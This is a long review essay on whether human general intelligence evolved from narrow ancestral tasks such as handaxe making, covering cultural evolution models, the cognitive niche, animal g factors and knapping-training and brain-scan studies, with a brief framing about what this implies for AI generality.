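If Heyes is right, the toddlers scored 86% partly because they had spent two and a half years among people who talked to them and played copying games. Culture would then have supplied some of the mental skills people use to acquire culture. Olivier Morin, of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, objects to the mechanism Heyes suggested, in which groups with better gadgets grew or multiplied at the expense of others. Literacy did not spread that way, and Morin asks why imitation or language should have.

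Heyes thinks humans are born with a genetic "starter kit" that makes them friendlier than other apes, more attentive to faces and voices, and better at general-purpose learning and self-control. In her account, general mechanisms then build the specialised ones. The four gadgets she examines in detail are all ways of learning from other people. She suspects that causal understanding, the ability that matters most for Yudkowsky's general problem-solver, is also a gadget, but she leaves that for future research.

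### Brains and culture driving each other

Big brains use a lot of energy, so anyone who credits culture with human success has to explain why brains grew. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) propose a feedback loop in which useful knowledge favours brains that can store more of it, and populations with bigger brains accumulate more knowledge, which favours still bigger brains.

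They tested the idea in a simulation. Each individual has a brain of size b and an amount of useful knowledge a, which cannot exceed b. The chance of dying before reproducing is

d = (b²/10,000) · e^(−λa/b)

where λ is the extent to which knowledge helps survival. An empty brain of size 50 carries a 25% risk of death. If its owner fills it with knowledge and λ is 1, the risk falls to about 9%. Individuals can acquire knowledge alone or from others, and their tendency to do one or the other evolves along with brain size.

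The model has four main inputs.

| Input | Meaning | What favoured a take-off |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity (τ) | How much of a teacher's knowledge a learner retains | Nearly perfect copying |
| Individual learning (ζ) | How well individuals fill their brains unaided | A middling level |
| Richness of the environment (λ) | How much knowledge helps survival | A high level |
| Reproductive skew (φ) | How far the most knowledgeable out-reproduce the rest | A low level, but not zero |

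The simulation's outputs are brain size, knowledge, group size, reliance on social learning and the length of the juvenile period. Muthukrishna and colleagues started with 50 groups of ten individuals who all learned alone. They ran the simulation for 200,000 generations, roughly the five to six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. They counted culture as cumulative if an average individual had less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the group's average knowledge unaided. Most runs never met this threshold, which fits the fact that many animals copy one another but only humans have built up technology like ours.

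Some of the simulation's results resemble data from real primates. Among simulated species that mostly learn socially, the correlation between brain size and group size was 0.72, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 in primates. The match was poor for brain size and the length of the juvenile period, where the correlation was 0.17 in the simulation and 0.61 in primates. A simulation can only show that the feedback loop would work under its assumptions, one of which is that a bigger brain holds more useful knowledge.

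The model represents knowledge as a single number, so it cannot distinguish a general mind from a large collection of special skills. It also leaves open which skills started the process, a point that *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* makes about such theories in general. Any skill could start the process if it is mentally demanding, needs accurate copying and helps its owner have more children. Toolmaking could qualify, so the cultural account is compatible with selection for knapping.

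### Does culture need a general mind first?

The main objection to this view is that culture cannot explain general minds if only general minds can have much culture. Somebody has to make the improvements, and a learner often has to work out what a teacher is trying to do before copying it usefully. Yudkowsky meant to illustrate this with his hypothetical chimpanzees, which could pass skills directly from brain to brain but would still never understand linear algebra.

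Muthukrishna and colleagues similarly found in their simulation that when individuals learned poorly on their own, there was little worth copying, and even populations that came to rely on social learning ended up with smaller brains and less knowledge. In their words, "Social learners benefit from smart ancestors." These ancestors need not have been very smart, however, as the researchers have in mind something like the inventiveness of chimpanzees.

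Boyd and colleagues tell a story about Greenland kayaks that partly supports both sides. Hunters there could not shoot from a kayak, because it veered off course while they aimed. In 1824 a prominent hunter called Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his, which failed. He then fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a European ship's rudder, but it was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters made crude copies and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden rudders steadied the kayak well enough to shoot from, and over the next 50 years hunters refined them into the modern keel. Reimer's analogy with ships took the kind of flexible reasoning that Yudkowsky has in mind, but the version that worked came from the younger hunters' poor copying and embarrassment.

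Henrich and his co-authors conclude from these cases that premise 3 overstates the role of the individual mind. Franklin's sailors had the same kind of brain as the Netsilik, yet they died. Boyd and colleagues accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee at planning and causal reasoning. They reject the claim that superior intelligence *alone* explains human adaptability, but Yudkowsky does not make that claim.

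Defenders of premise 3 can compare species instead of expeditions. Although Herrmann's apes had grown up in close contact with people, they learned almost nothing from the demonstrations. Amundsen's Norwegians learned to live in the Arctic within two winters. An animal that can learn another people's skills in an unfamiliar climate is already general in an important sense, regardless of who invented those skills.

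The second comparison seems more relevant to premise 3, which is about what made humans general, not why some humans outlive others. But it supports a weaker premise than the original. Evolved minds gave people the capacity to learn almost anything, while most of what they can do comes from other people. There may be no good answer to which contributed *more*, because neither produces much without the other, and in Muthukrishna's model each partly causes the other. Pope's objection to the comparison with AI needs only the weaker premise that culture contributed a great deal.

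### Able brains and simple tools

If the range of human abilities depends on accumulated knowledge, there should be long periods in which hominins had capable brains but few accomplishments. The era of the handaxe is an obvious candidate. According to *The Evolution of Intelligence (2013)*, the handaxe was almost the only kind of tool to survive from a period of over a million years, and its design hardly changed, even though *Homo erectus* had a large brain. Heyes thinks the genetic starter kit was in place for much of this time, and that population changes about 250,000 years ago set off the cultural evolution of new ways of thinking.

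But less able minds would also have left simple tools. Herrmann and colleagues interpret the same period this way, and suggest that *Homo erectus* probably still lacked the crucial social skills, partly because its brain grew quickly in early life, as a chimpanzee's does. A long delay before better tools appeared supports the cultural view only if there is separate evidence that the toolmakers could have learned to make them.

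A more distinctive prediction is that technology improves when populations grow or come into contact, even if brains stay the same. In *Why societies vary in their rates of innovation*, Henrich (2009) argues that more people make more lucky discoveries, and that more contact gives each learner more skilled people to copy. Small, isolated groups should lose skills, as the Polar Inuit did and as Henrich argues the Tasmanians did.

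In Muthukrishna's simulation, brains shrank while copiers were replacing those who learned alone, because copiers could get the knowledge without the brainpower needed to discover it. Brains grew again once copiers had taken over. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why human brains have become smaller in the last 10,000 to 20,000 years. The timing fits this explanation poorly, since people had depended on culture for far longer than that, and their bodies also shrank over the same period.

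## The view that selection was never narrow

Several researchers reject Premise 1, that natural selection shaped hominins on a small range of tasks. They think that even getting food involved many kinds of problem, and that the climate and other people kept adding new ones. If they are right, human history is not a precedent for general capability arising from narrow training.

### The cognitive niche

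Pinker, in *The cognitive niche* (2010), begins his explanation of the human mind with the fact that nearly everything an animal eats, apart from fruit, is part of another organism that would do better to keep it. Animals protect themselves with speed, stealth or armour, and plants with poisons. Most species overcome these defences only by evolving over many generations, while their prey evolve too. People can invent a trap, or a way to soak the poison out of a root, within a lifetime, which is too fast for the prey to evolve new defences. John Tooby and Irven DeVore had earlier named this way of living the cognitive niche.

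One of Pinker's examples is an armadillo hunt that the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon recorded among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects that gathers nowhere else. They burned crust from old termite nests at the entrance, fanned the smoke in and sealed the other exits it came out of. They put their ears to the ground to listen for the animal and dug several times without success. Finally, one man tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it so that the others could hear where the knot was. They dug there and found the armadillo.

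"Catching armadillos" would be a single entry on a list of ancestral tasks, yet this hunt drew on knowledge of insects, smoke and geometry, and the hunters improvised part of it. So a short list of tasks doesn't show that the tasks were narrow. A better test is whether one fixed routine would nearly always work. No fixed routine would have caught that armadillo, but some digging wasps have one for measuring a burrow before they put a larva in it. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) mentions that an interrupted wasp has to start the routine again from the beginning.

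Pinker argues that selection favoured causal reasoning, cooperation between non-relatives and language together, because each makes the others more valuable. Someone who teaches a friend to fish keeps the skill, so language lets people trade knowledge while giving up almost nothing. This gives them a reason to cooperate, but they will only share what they know with people they trust. This knowledge takes a long time to learn. Among hunter-gatherers, men eat more than they bring home until about the age of 18, and their output peaks at 32.

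Pinker suggests that this happened to hominins and not to some other animal because they already had grasping hands, an upright walk, a taste for meat and a life in groups, all of which made intelligence more useful. He rejects explanations that rely on one behaviour, such as throwing weapons, or on one change of climate, because these probably did not last through the millions of years in which brains grew. That objection is weak against toolmaking as an explanation, however, since Key and colleagues think hominins in Africa made stone tools without a break for nearly two million years.

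Pinker also responds to Wallace, who could not see how selection had produced mathematical ability. He argues partly that people are not naturally very good at abstract thought. In most times and places they have counted only "one, two, many", and their intuitions about moving objects are closer to medieval physics than to Newton's.

Still, some people invented modern physics and others can learn it. Pinker explains this by what he calls metaphorical abstraction, in which people apply ways of thinking about space and force to other subjects. In English a messenger can go from Paris to Istanbul, an inheritance can go to Fred, and a meeting can go from three to four o'clock. The logic carries over too. A ball that moves from X to Y is now at Y and was not there before, and if Michael gives Lisa the ball, she now owns it and did not before. The statement "if Rose had not pushed the door, it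 would have stayed shut" has the same form as a scientist's claim about a cause. Because people can also combine such ideas into longer chains, a mind that evolved to handle objects could come to handle variables and equations.

Children's mistakes suggest that these are more than set phrases. One child asked, "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?", using a spatial word for time in a way no adult would have taught her. In experiments, simple spatial reasoning also interferes with people's thoughts about time and possession. This is decent evidence that people connect space with time and possession, but it doesn't show that the connection makes advanced mathematics possible.

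Pinker and Yudkowsky both think that people prove theorems with mental abilities that selection favoured for other purposes. Pinker also accepts that adaptations to the cognitive niche are not enough for science. If he is right about the variety of ancestral tasks, the gap between those tasks and building a moon rocket is smaller than Wallace thought, but some of it remains.

### Changing climates and changing rivals

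The palaeoanthropologist Rick Potts, of the Smithsonian Institution, gives a leading role to repeated swings in climate rather than a single change. Over the last few million years, the swings between warm and cool, and wet and dry, grew larger. Potts's hypothesis, variability selection, is that they favoured hominins who could cope with many conditions over those suited to only one.

In a made-up example, grassland specialists multiply by 1.3 in a dry period and by 0.7 in a wet one, while flexible individuals exactly replace themselves in both. The average multiplier is 1 for both groups, but after one dry and one wet period the specialists have shrunk to 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91 of their original number, while the number of flexible individuals is unchanged.

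The timing matters a great deal. In Yudkowsky's example, a mutation with a 3% advantage took about 22,000 years to spread. For much of the early Ice Age, climate followed a cycle of about 41,000 years, so conditions might reverse just as such a mutation finished spreading. A specialisation with a much larger advantage could take over well before the reversal, perhaps leaving few flexible individuals to benefit from it. A more basic difficulty is that antelopes and pigs lived through the same swings in Africa without becoming general thinkers.

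Evidence from living animals gives this view some support. Burkart and colleagues report that birds, mammals, reptiles and amphibians, and perhaps fish, are more likely to establish themselves in new places if their species has a larger brain. But they point out that a better memory or a better understanding of predators' tracks would help almost any animal. The benefits of flexibility alone therefore can't explain why so few species have much of it, and an explanation must also consider its disadvantages.

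Other researchers, beginning with Alison Jolly in 1966 and Nicholas Humphrey in 1976, think that the hardest problems were social. Social problems get harder as rivals learn, because a trick works less well once they expect it, while a nut is no harder to crack when more animals can crack it. Primates that deceive one another more, or live in more complex groups, tend to have larger brains. But so do primates that extract hidden food, so it is hard to credit social life alone.

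Social problems also seem able to produce social specialists. Hyenas match the larger monkeys on tests of social skill, but there is no evidence that they are equally good at anything else. Marmosets and their close relatives do better than capuchins and squirrel monkeys at social tasks and worse at physical ones. These cases count against any simple claim that a complicated social life makes a mind general, and against Yudkowsky's sketch, in which outwitting other people did much to produce that generality.

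### How could selection prepare a mind for new problems?

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby raised a difficulty for the view that selection favoured general intelligence. Selection works on problems that recur over many generations, because only then can a helpful gene spread. A new problem has not recurred, so it is unclear how selection could build a mind to solve it.

Cosmides and Tooby also doubt that an all-purpose learner would survive for long. It would have to work out which of the countless things around it mattered, then choose among a huge number of possible actions. Even six steps with ten options each give a million possible sequences, too many to consider when a leopard is approaching. Specialised mechanisms avoid this problem by having most of the answer built in. Some birds that store food, for example, have an excellent memory for places without being unusually clever in other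 ways. Cosmides and Tooby therefore favour a mind with many specialised mechanisms. They think flexible thought comes from combining these mechanisms and keeping track of where and when a piece of information holds.

The psychologists Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald replied that goals such as finding food and staying safe recur in every generation, even when the means of reaching them change. An animal that finds food rewarding can try things out and repeat whatever works, so selection can favour an ability to learn that also works on problems the animal's ancestors never faced. A laboratory rat, for example, can learn to press a lever for food, although its wild ancestors never saw a lever. Chiappe and MacDonald count conditioning, working memory and general reasoning among the domain-general mechanisms that evolved for solving unfamiliar problems.

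That explains the recurrence, but the learner still has too many options. Burkart and colleagues suggest that other animals do much to narrow them. A young primate that follows its mother and handles what she handles doesn't have to consider every object in the forest. They add that a skill can look inborn after enough practice. Chimpanzees from communities that use sticks immediately see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities do not. Quick, effortless skill in an adult is therefore poor evidence that evolution built a special mechanism for it.

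Kenneth Koenigshofer, another psychologist, thinks no problem is wholly new. Particular situations change, but relations such as cause and effect, similarity, and one event predicting another have recurred in every generation. A mind that represents these relations in the abstract can apply them to a fishing net or a steam engine. On his view, general intelligence is an adaptation to these old and stable relations, and the puzzle that Cosmides and Tooby set out disappears.

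This seems the best answer to their puzzle, and it makes Yudkowsky's suggestion that very different tasks share a structure somewhat more concrete. But if every species, including koalas, could exploit relations such as cause and effect, Koenigshofer's account still needs to explain why hominins exploited them so much further.

### Is there general ability in other animals?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this with a number called g, which they calculate from the correlations between the tests. In the simplest model, person i's score on test j is

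score = λⱼ · gᵢ + sᵢⱼ

where gᵢ is the person's general level, λⱼ is how strongly the test depends on it, and sᵢⱼ is everything particular to that person on that test. In humans g typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in scores. Burkart and colleagues reviewed attempts to find the same pattern in other animals, both among individuals of one species and among whole species.

| Animals compared | Tests or behaviours | Result |
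|---|---|---|
| Mice, many studies | Usually five or more learning tasks | A general factor, typically 30–40% of the variation |
| 30 rhesus macaques | Six tasks | A general factor, 48% |
| 106 chimpanzees | 15 physical and social tasks | Two factors, no general one |
| 99 chimpanzees | 13 tasks from the same battery | A general factor, 53% heritable |
| 68 border collies | Six tasks | A general factor, 17% |
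| 62 primate species | Reports of five behaviours, including tool use and deception | A general factor, 65% |
| 99 animals from seven primate species | 17 tasks | No general factor |

The evidence from mice is the most convincing, although one study of 60 mice found no general factor (g). Mice with higher g were better at working out what an unfamiliar item meant by ruling out the alternatives. Training the working memory of 29 mice raised their g, largely by improving their attention. Herrmann and colleagues compared 106 chimpanzees with toddlers, and neither group's scores yielded a single general factor, so that set of tests may be bad at detecting one.

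Many specialists wrote commentaries on the review, and several denied that a general factor implies a general mind. Franck Ramus argues that test scores will correlate even if the mind consists entirely of specialised mechanisms, because each gene affects several brain functions and each function affects several test scores. Similarly, neglected cars tend to have both worse brakes and worse headlights than well-kept ones, although separate parts do the braking and the lighting. Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch add that most mutations with any effect do harm, so a mutation that affects several abilities will usually make all of them worse.

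Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". They also found a weakness in comparisons between wild primates. Researchers watching a large group see more of everything, including tool use, deception and innovation, so species that live in large groups will seem cleverer in every respect unless the researchers correct for the number of animals. Another commentator, Ludwig Huber, notes that New Caledonian crows and woodpecker finches are famous for using tools but have not clearly outperformed their non-tool-using relatives in experiments.

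Burkart and colleagues argued against the purely specialised mind by pointing out that species with a high general score also tend to have larger brains and more self-control. The general score accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in self-control. If each species had its own collection of separate mechanisms, one would expect some species to excel at one thing and others at another, with no consistent ranking. Ramus's argument also applies to much of this evidence, because species differ in genes that each affect several functions.

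The training experiment is harder for him to explain, since training changes no genes. If improving one ability improves performance on a range of other tests, the tests probably share something. Jayden van Horik and Stephen Lea suggest it may only be attention, or the speed at which an animal learns any association. But learning many kinds of things quickly is close to what general capability means.

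If mice have even a modest general ability, it may be far older than stone tools. Hominin evolution would then have enlarged that ability instead of creating it, and the argument from handaxes would need to explain only the enlargement. Louis Matzel and Bruno Sauce caution that general intelligence could also have evolved separately in different groups, such as mammals and birds.

### From many tasks to a general mind

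Someone who rejects premise 1 can still draw a lesson for AI from human evolution, which is that a narrow objective, reproductive fitness, produced a general mind when hominins had to pursue it across very varied tasks. That is relevant to a language model trained on most of the public internet, but hardly to a program trained only on chess. The lesson also holds only if varied tasks favour a general mind over a large set of specialised mechanisms.

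Selection for many different tasks need not produce a general learner. Suppose that an animal faces n tasks, that a specialised mechanism for each reduces its fitness by c, and that a general learner for all of them reduces it by K. If both perform equally well, selection favours the general learner only when nc is greater than K. Insects and fish manage some sophisticated skills with tiny brains, so c can be very small. K is large, since a general learner needs energy-hungry brain tissue and a long childhood, and may die before it has learned what it needs. Variety alone therefore favours general learning only if n is enormous. Tasks that change faster than genes can evolve are a stronger reason for general learning, because no inherited specialised mechanism then stays useful for long.

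Burkart and colleagues argue that a general mind can evolve only in species whose young learn from others, because copying adults who have survived makes learning less risky. Kay Holekamp and Risto Miikkulainen object that octopuses live alone, die young and have many predators, yet use tools, play and recognise individual people. The two researchers think unpredictable surroundings better explain how general minds evolve.

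Proponents of this view also draw on experiments with simulated evolution, where programs usually evolve only a small set of skills. Christopher Stanton and Jeff Clune produced simulated agents that explored and picked up many skills, but they rewarded the agents directly for showing as many different behaviours as possible. Natural selection favours varied behaviour only when it leads to more offspring.

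Broad selection and narrow selection that happened to overshoot would both produce a general mind, so having one doesn't show which occurred in humans. What people find easy is better evidence. If selection fitted the mind to a wide range of ancestral problems, people should learn such problems quickly and struggle with unfamiliar ones, even simple ones. If selection for a few tasks happened to produce one general method, difficulty should depend more on how complicated a problem is. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes far less computation than recognising a friend's face, yet most people find it much harder. This suggests that selection fitted the mind at least partly to ancestral problems, though it does less to explain how people eventually learn to multiply.

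The order of events could also help. If selection was broad, hominins should already have been dealing with varied foods, habitats and social problems while their brains were growing. An overshoot is more plausible if their lives stayed simple and repetitive until their brains were already large. But stone tools alone would make almost any way of life look repetitive, since the vine, smoke and termite crust that the Yanomamö hunters used would have left an archaeologist almost nothing to find.

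## What making a handaxe demands, and whether it trains anything general

People can still make handaxes from flint, so archaeologists have taught volunteers to do it, tested them along the way and scanned their brains. These experiments bear on premise 1 because the handaxe is the standard example of a narrow ancestral task. They also come closest to a direct test of whether such a task could make a person's mind more general.

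Three claims about knapping are easy to confuse. People with better general abilities, such as planning, may learn to knap faster. Practice at knapping may change the brain, and it may also improve unrelated skills, which is called far transfer. Any of these could be true without the others, and researchers have much less evidence about far transfer than about the other two.

### From a lump of flint to a handaxe

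The handaxes from Boxgrove in southern England are about 500,000 years old and among the finest of the late Acheulean. Pargeter, Khreisheh and Stout (2019, *Understanding stone tool-making skill acquisition*) taught beginners to make similar ones. The instructor graded the beginners on ten parts of the task, from choosing a hammerstone to knowing when to stop.

The knapper first roughs out the shape with a stone hammer. She looks for a place where two surfaces meet at less than a right angle, because a blow on a blunter edge rarely detaches a flake. After striking off a flake, she turns the stone over and uses the hollow it left as the surface for her next blow. Working round the stone this way gives it one continuous edge, roughly midway between two bulging faces.

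By now the outline may look like a handaxe, but the stone is usually much too thick. Archaeologists often judge this by dividing the width by the thickness. Thinning is awkward because every flake struck from the edge also removes some width. Suppose a piece is 100 mm wide and 50 mm thick, a ratio of 2. If short flakes remove 20 mm of width and only 5 mm of thickness, the ratio falls to 80/45, or about 1.8, so the piece is thicker relative to its width than before. If longer flakes across the face remove 20 mm of thickness for the same loss of width, the ratio rises to 80/30, or about 2.7.

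A blow hard enough to send a flake that far tends to crumble a sharp edge. The knapper therefore prepares a platform, the small area she is about to hit, by grinding the edge or chipping tiny flakes off it until it is strong and has the right angle. Then she often changes to a softer hammer of antler or bone. Preparing a platform blunts the edge she is trying to sharpen, so a beginner can easily mistake it for a step backwards. It is also hard on the hands. *Manual restrictions on Palaeolithic technological behaviours* reports that it takes significantly more pressure than striking flakes with either kind of hammer.

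Knapping often goes wrong. A flake may snap off short and leave a ledge, called a step fracture, and the next flake tends to stop there too. Hitting the same place harder usually adds another ledge, so the knapper has to approach it from a different direction, which uses up more stone. According to Stout, the blows must be powerful and land within a few millimetres of their target, and they are too fast to correct in mid-swing. He thinks the difficulty lies in making a handaxe, not in imagining one. He needed about 300 hours of practice to match the Boxgrove knappers.

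Making a handaxe is less routine than it sounds. No two lumps of flint break alike, and the knapper has to keep goals within goals in mind. To make the tool thinner she needs a long flake, which requires a platform, and to make the platform she first has to grind an edge. The task is still narrow in the sense that matters most for the argument, since all the variety is in how stone breaks.

### What a tool can prove about its maker

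Archaeologists try to infer from a handaxe only the minimum mental ability needed to make it. Putt, Wijeakumar and colleagues (2017) reason in *The functional brain networks that underlie Early Stone Age tool manufacture* that if extinct hominins made the same tools by the same sequence of steps, they probably had at least the minimum mental operations that living people use to do it.

A handaxe shows only the minimum ability its maker must have had. Someone who could have learned algebra may have left behind nothing but a handaxe, and the maker of a crude handaxe may have been capable of better work. *The skills of handaxe making* (2025), a study of the later Acheulean in the southern Levant, found that knappers put less skill into handaxes at sites that people occupied repeatedly, apparently because they wanted quick tools for everyday jobs. It also found that knappers worked more skilfully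 when they started with a larger piece of stone.

A rough, two-sided lump may require no plan for its overall shape. Pargeter and colleagues report that some beginners' failed handaxes had much the same form as pieces from experiments in which knappers removed flakes at random. The Boxgrove handaxes are much better evidence of planning, because thin, symmetrical pieces with prepared platforms are very unlikely to result from random flaking.

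Deciding what counts as the minimum is harder. A volunteer who talks herself through each step uses language to make a handaxe, but somebody else may manage without it. The finished handaxe would not show the difference, just as a typed page does not show whether the typist looked at the keys. The rule is safe only for abilities that every successful maker needs, and researchers can look for those only among living people, nearly all of whom grew up with speech and many tools.

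Hecht, Gutman and colleagues (2014), in *Acquisition of Paleolithic toolmaking abilities involves structural remodeling to inferior frontoparietal regions*, give two reasons for using living volunteers. First, they concentrate on brain systems for tool use that humans share with other primates, and extinct hominins are unlikely to have organised these systems completely differently. Second, they argue that living people make a conservative test. Modern brains are probably already well adapted to tools, so if knapping still changes them, it would have strained an ancestor's brain at least as much.

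The first defence is reasonable. The second is right about strain, but it doesn't follow that the ancestor's brain would have responded in the same way. A less adaptable brain might have changed less under the same practice, and the ancestor might have remained a bad knapper.

### Who learns quickly

Pargeter and colleagues ran the most informative study of learning, with 26 participants aged 21 to 48 who had no experience of knapping. Seventeen took lessons with Nada Khreisheh, who had ten years' practice, and the other nine served as a comparison group without lessons. Sessions lasted up to three hours. Six trainees left early, and the other eleven completed between 74 and 89 hours. The group used more than a tonne of flint.

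Before the first lesson, and then after about every ten hours of training, each trainee made a handaxe alone while Khreisheh marked the work. Her marks depended partly on her impressions, so the team built a statistical model to predict them from measurements of the finished tool. The model, called a random forest, averages the predictions of thousands of decision trees, each built from a different random sample of the data. Six measurements were enough, including symmetry and the share of the edge with flaking on both sides. The model's scores typically differed from Khreisheh's by about half a point on a scale that went up to five. They were also a better guide to a trainee's progress than her marks. The model's scores for the first handaxe had a correlation of 0.46 with scores for the last, compared with 0.08 for Khreisheh's first marks.

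The trainees improved quickly for about 30 hours and then stuck at a score just below 3.5, with signs of another rise near the end. None of them reached the level of Boxgrove. To estimate how long that would take, Pargeter and colleagues fitted a straight line to each person's score and the square root of the hours of training. In symbols,

score = a + b√h

where h is the number of hours, a the starting score and b the rate of improvement. A perfect score of 5 then takes ((5 − a)/b)² hours. Someone who starts at 1.5 with a rate of 0.233 needs about 225 hours, which happens to be the median estimate for the group. The estimates ranged from 121 to 441 hours. Because of the square, a person who improves at half the rate needs four times as long, so modest differences in aptitude become large differences in time. The longest estimates also depend on extending the line far beyond anything the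 trainees actually did.

Before training, the participants took two standard tests. The Tower of London measures planning by having people move beads between pegs to match a pattern in as few moves as possible. In the Wisconsin Card Sort, people match cards by a rule that changes without warning, and the score counts how often they stick to the old rule. Scores on both tests were somewhat related to knapping performance, but mainly during the early period of rapid learning.

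| Correlation of test errors with handaxe score | Planning test | Card-sorting test |
|---|---|---|
| First handaxe, before any lessons | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Second | −0.33 | −0.36 |
| Third | −0.31 | −0.28 |
| Fourth | −0.04 | −0.21 |

After the fourth handaxe, neither test result was closely related to people's scores. Their scores correlated instead with how many hours per day they practised, at 0.4.

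There is weak evidence that general abilities help people learn to knap. Performance on the card test accounts for only about an eighth of the variance between trainees, even where the correlation is strongest (0.36 squared is 0.13). With so few people, the true correlation could also be close to zero.

Pargeter and colleagues attribute the fading of the effect to chunking, in which a learner packs many separate items into one unit of long-term memory. A chess expert, for example, can remember the positions of 15 pieces as the "King's Indian Defence". Beginners have to work out each step, which takes planning and attention, while experienced knappers can rely on units they have already stored. On this account, general ability matters most while a skill is new, and practice gradually replaces it with knowledge specific to the skill.

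People also differ in physical traits, such as grip strength, that may affect how well they knap. *Kid Knapping* (Beney Kilgore, 2023) compared 19 children aged 8 to 13 with 30 adults aged 18 to 38, all of whom practised simple Oldowan-style flaking for half an hour a day over five days. The adults generally did better, both at knapping and on tests of mental and motor ability. That comparison can't isolate the effect of planning, because adults differ from children in many other ways. The men also produced better-quality flakes than the women, which Beney Kilgore suggests may be due to their stronger grip. Selection for knapping skill might therefore have favoured a strong grip as readily as intelligence, at least for the simplest tools.

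### What practice does to the brain

In *Cognitive Demands of Lower Paleolithic Toolmaking*, Stout, Hecht and colleagues (2015) report on six archaeology students at the University of Exeter who practised making Oldowan flakes, handaxes and Levallois cores for an average of 167 hours over 22 months. By the end, the total area of the flakes they struck in a test had tripled, from about 6,250 to 19,000 square millimetres. Their handaxes had hardly become thinner. The ratio of width to thickness averaged 2.23 at the first evaluation and 2.25 at the last. The students never reached basic competence at Levallois.

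Two differences between the studies may explain why Pargeter's trainees made rapid early progress in fewer hours. The Exeter students divided their time between three techniques, and the ratio measures only thinness, which is about the last thing a handaxe-maker masters. Pargeter's scores also gave credit for symmetry and a well-flaked edge.

The students had three brain scans during the course. In the scanner, they watched short videos in which a red dot marked the next blow on a partly worked stone and a white patch showed the flake it would supposedly detach. For some videos, they judged whether the flake was realistic. For others, they judged whether the blow was sensible, given the tool the knapper was trying to make. They became steadily better at judging strategy, but no better at predicting flakes.

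Students who did well on the handaxe videos also made thinner handaxes (a rank correlation of 0.75), while for Oldowan flaking the relationship was weaker and could have been chance. At the final scan, correct answers about strategy were associated with more activity in a part of the left frontal lobe that helps people hold and rearrange information in mind. Stout and colleagues conclude that making handaxes requires deliberate evaluation and making simple flakes does not. That fits the way the tools are made, since an Oldowan knapper who spoils one flake can strike another. But these results come from six people. People also learn to judge whether a blow suits a handaxe by knapping, so judging it well isn't evidence of a general talent for strategy.

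Hecht and colleagues looked for structural changes in the brains of the same six students. They measured fractional anisotropy, which describes how water moves through white matter, the fibres that connect brain regions. It is zero if water spreads equally in every direction and approaches one if water moves along a single line, as it tends to do in tightly bundled fibres. Fractional anisotropy rose in connections between the frontal and parietal lobes during the first nine or ten months, when the students trained intensively, and fell over the next eleven months, when they trained less. The changes were related to hours of practice and to accuracy in a separate task, in which the students had a fifth of a second to hit a target one or two centimetres wide. Ageing alone would not produce a rise followed by a fall, so practice is the likely cause.

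The result did not replicate cleanly. Hecht, Pargeter and colleagues (2023), in *Neuroplasticity enables bio-cultural feedback in Paleolithic stone-tool making*, scanned 17 of Khreisheh's trainees and 16 people who had no training. Fractional anisotropy did not change consistently in the trained group. The researchers then tried a more sensitive method, which aligns fibre directions across people, and found an increase in a connection between the right frontal and parietal lobes. It is encouraging that the location agrees with the earlier study, but a positive result from a second method, tried after the first found nothing, deserves less confidence than one from a method chosen in advance. The researchers think their new volunteers may have been too varied to change in the same way, whereas the Exeter students were all young archaeologists who trained together on field trips.

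Even if both results hold, they do not show that knapping is special. Hecht and colleagues cite studies that found brain changes in adults who learned to juggle, balance on a seesaw-like platform or speak a second language. Learning to juggle had this effect even though nobody thinks our ancestors were selected for juggling. A brain change after practice shows that a person learned something, but not how widely the learning applies.

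### Handaxes, speech and the piano

Functional scans can address whether knapping uses parts of the brain that also serve other purposes. Putt and colleagues taught 31 people to make Oldowan and Acheulean tools over seven sessions. All watched the same videos of an expert whose face was out of view, but 15 heard his explanations and 16 watched with the sound off. The researchers measured blood oxygen in the brain by shining near-infrared light through the skull, a method that lets people move while they work. For comparison, the participants also banged two rocks together without trying to make anything.

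Making handaxes produced more activity than Oldowan flaking in brain areas that hold visual information in mind, plan sequences of movements, and combine sound with sight and touch. Putt and colleagues suggest that the knappers listened to each impact to judge whether a platform was ready. They point out that nearly the same network is active when trained pianists play.

Earlier scans by Stout and others had linked handaxe making to the right inferior frontal gyrus, the counterpart of an area in the left hemisphere that is important for speech. This encouraged the idea that language evolved by reusing brain circuits for toolmaking. Putt and colleagues found more activity in one part of that region in people who had heard the explanations than in those who had learned in silence. The most likely reason is that the people who heard the explanations were talking to themselves, and interviews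 afterwards supported this. If so, by the rule of least ability, making a handaxe requires less ability than the earlier scans suggested. The finding also makes the 2023 white matter results harder to interpret, because Khreisheh's trainees all learned from a teacher who talked, and the connection that changed leads to the same region.

The overlap with piano-playing gives some support to the view that the brain reuses its parts. Whatever mechanisms pianists and knappers share must have evolved for something other than piano-playing, whether that was making stone tools or an older kind of skilled movement. Separate mechanisms for each task would have counted strongly against Yudkowsky's argument, and these scans do not show them. But each region contains millions of neurons, and two tasks could use different circuits within it. Piano-playing and knapping are also fairly similar tasks, since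 both demand fast, accurate hands and a good ear. Connecting knapping with mathematical proof would require finding a similar overlap between knapping and abstract reasoning.

### Does knapping improve anything else?

None of these teams set out to test far transfer. Pargeter and colleagues gave the planning and card-sorting tests before the lessons, so the results can't show whether the lessons made anyone better at planning. A proper study of transfer would repeat the tests after the lessons and compare the trainees with people who had spent the same 80 hours on some other absorbing activity. It would also need many more people, because an experiment with only the eleven trainees left at the end could detect only a very large benefit.

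The closest evidence is about transfer in the opposite direction, from other crafts to knapping. In the 2023 study, trainees with more than ten years' experience of crafts that use large movements, such as carpentry and sculpture, made better handaxes on their first attempt, and their white matter changed more over the course. Years of fine handwork such as beading or weaving gave no clear advantage. This is consistent with skills transferring mainly to similar skills.

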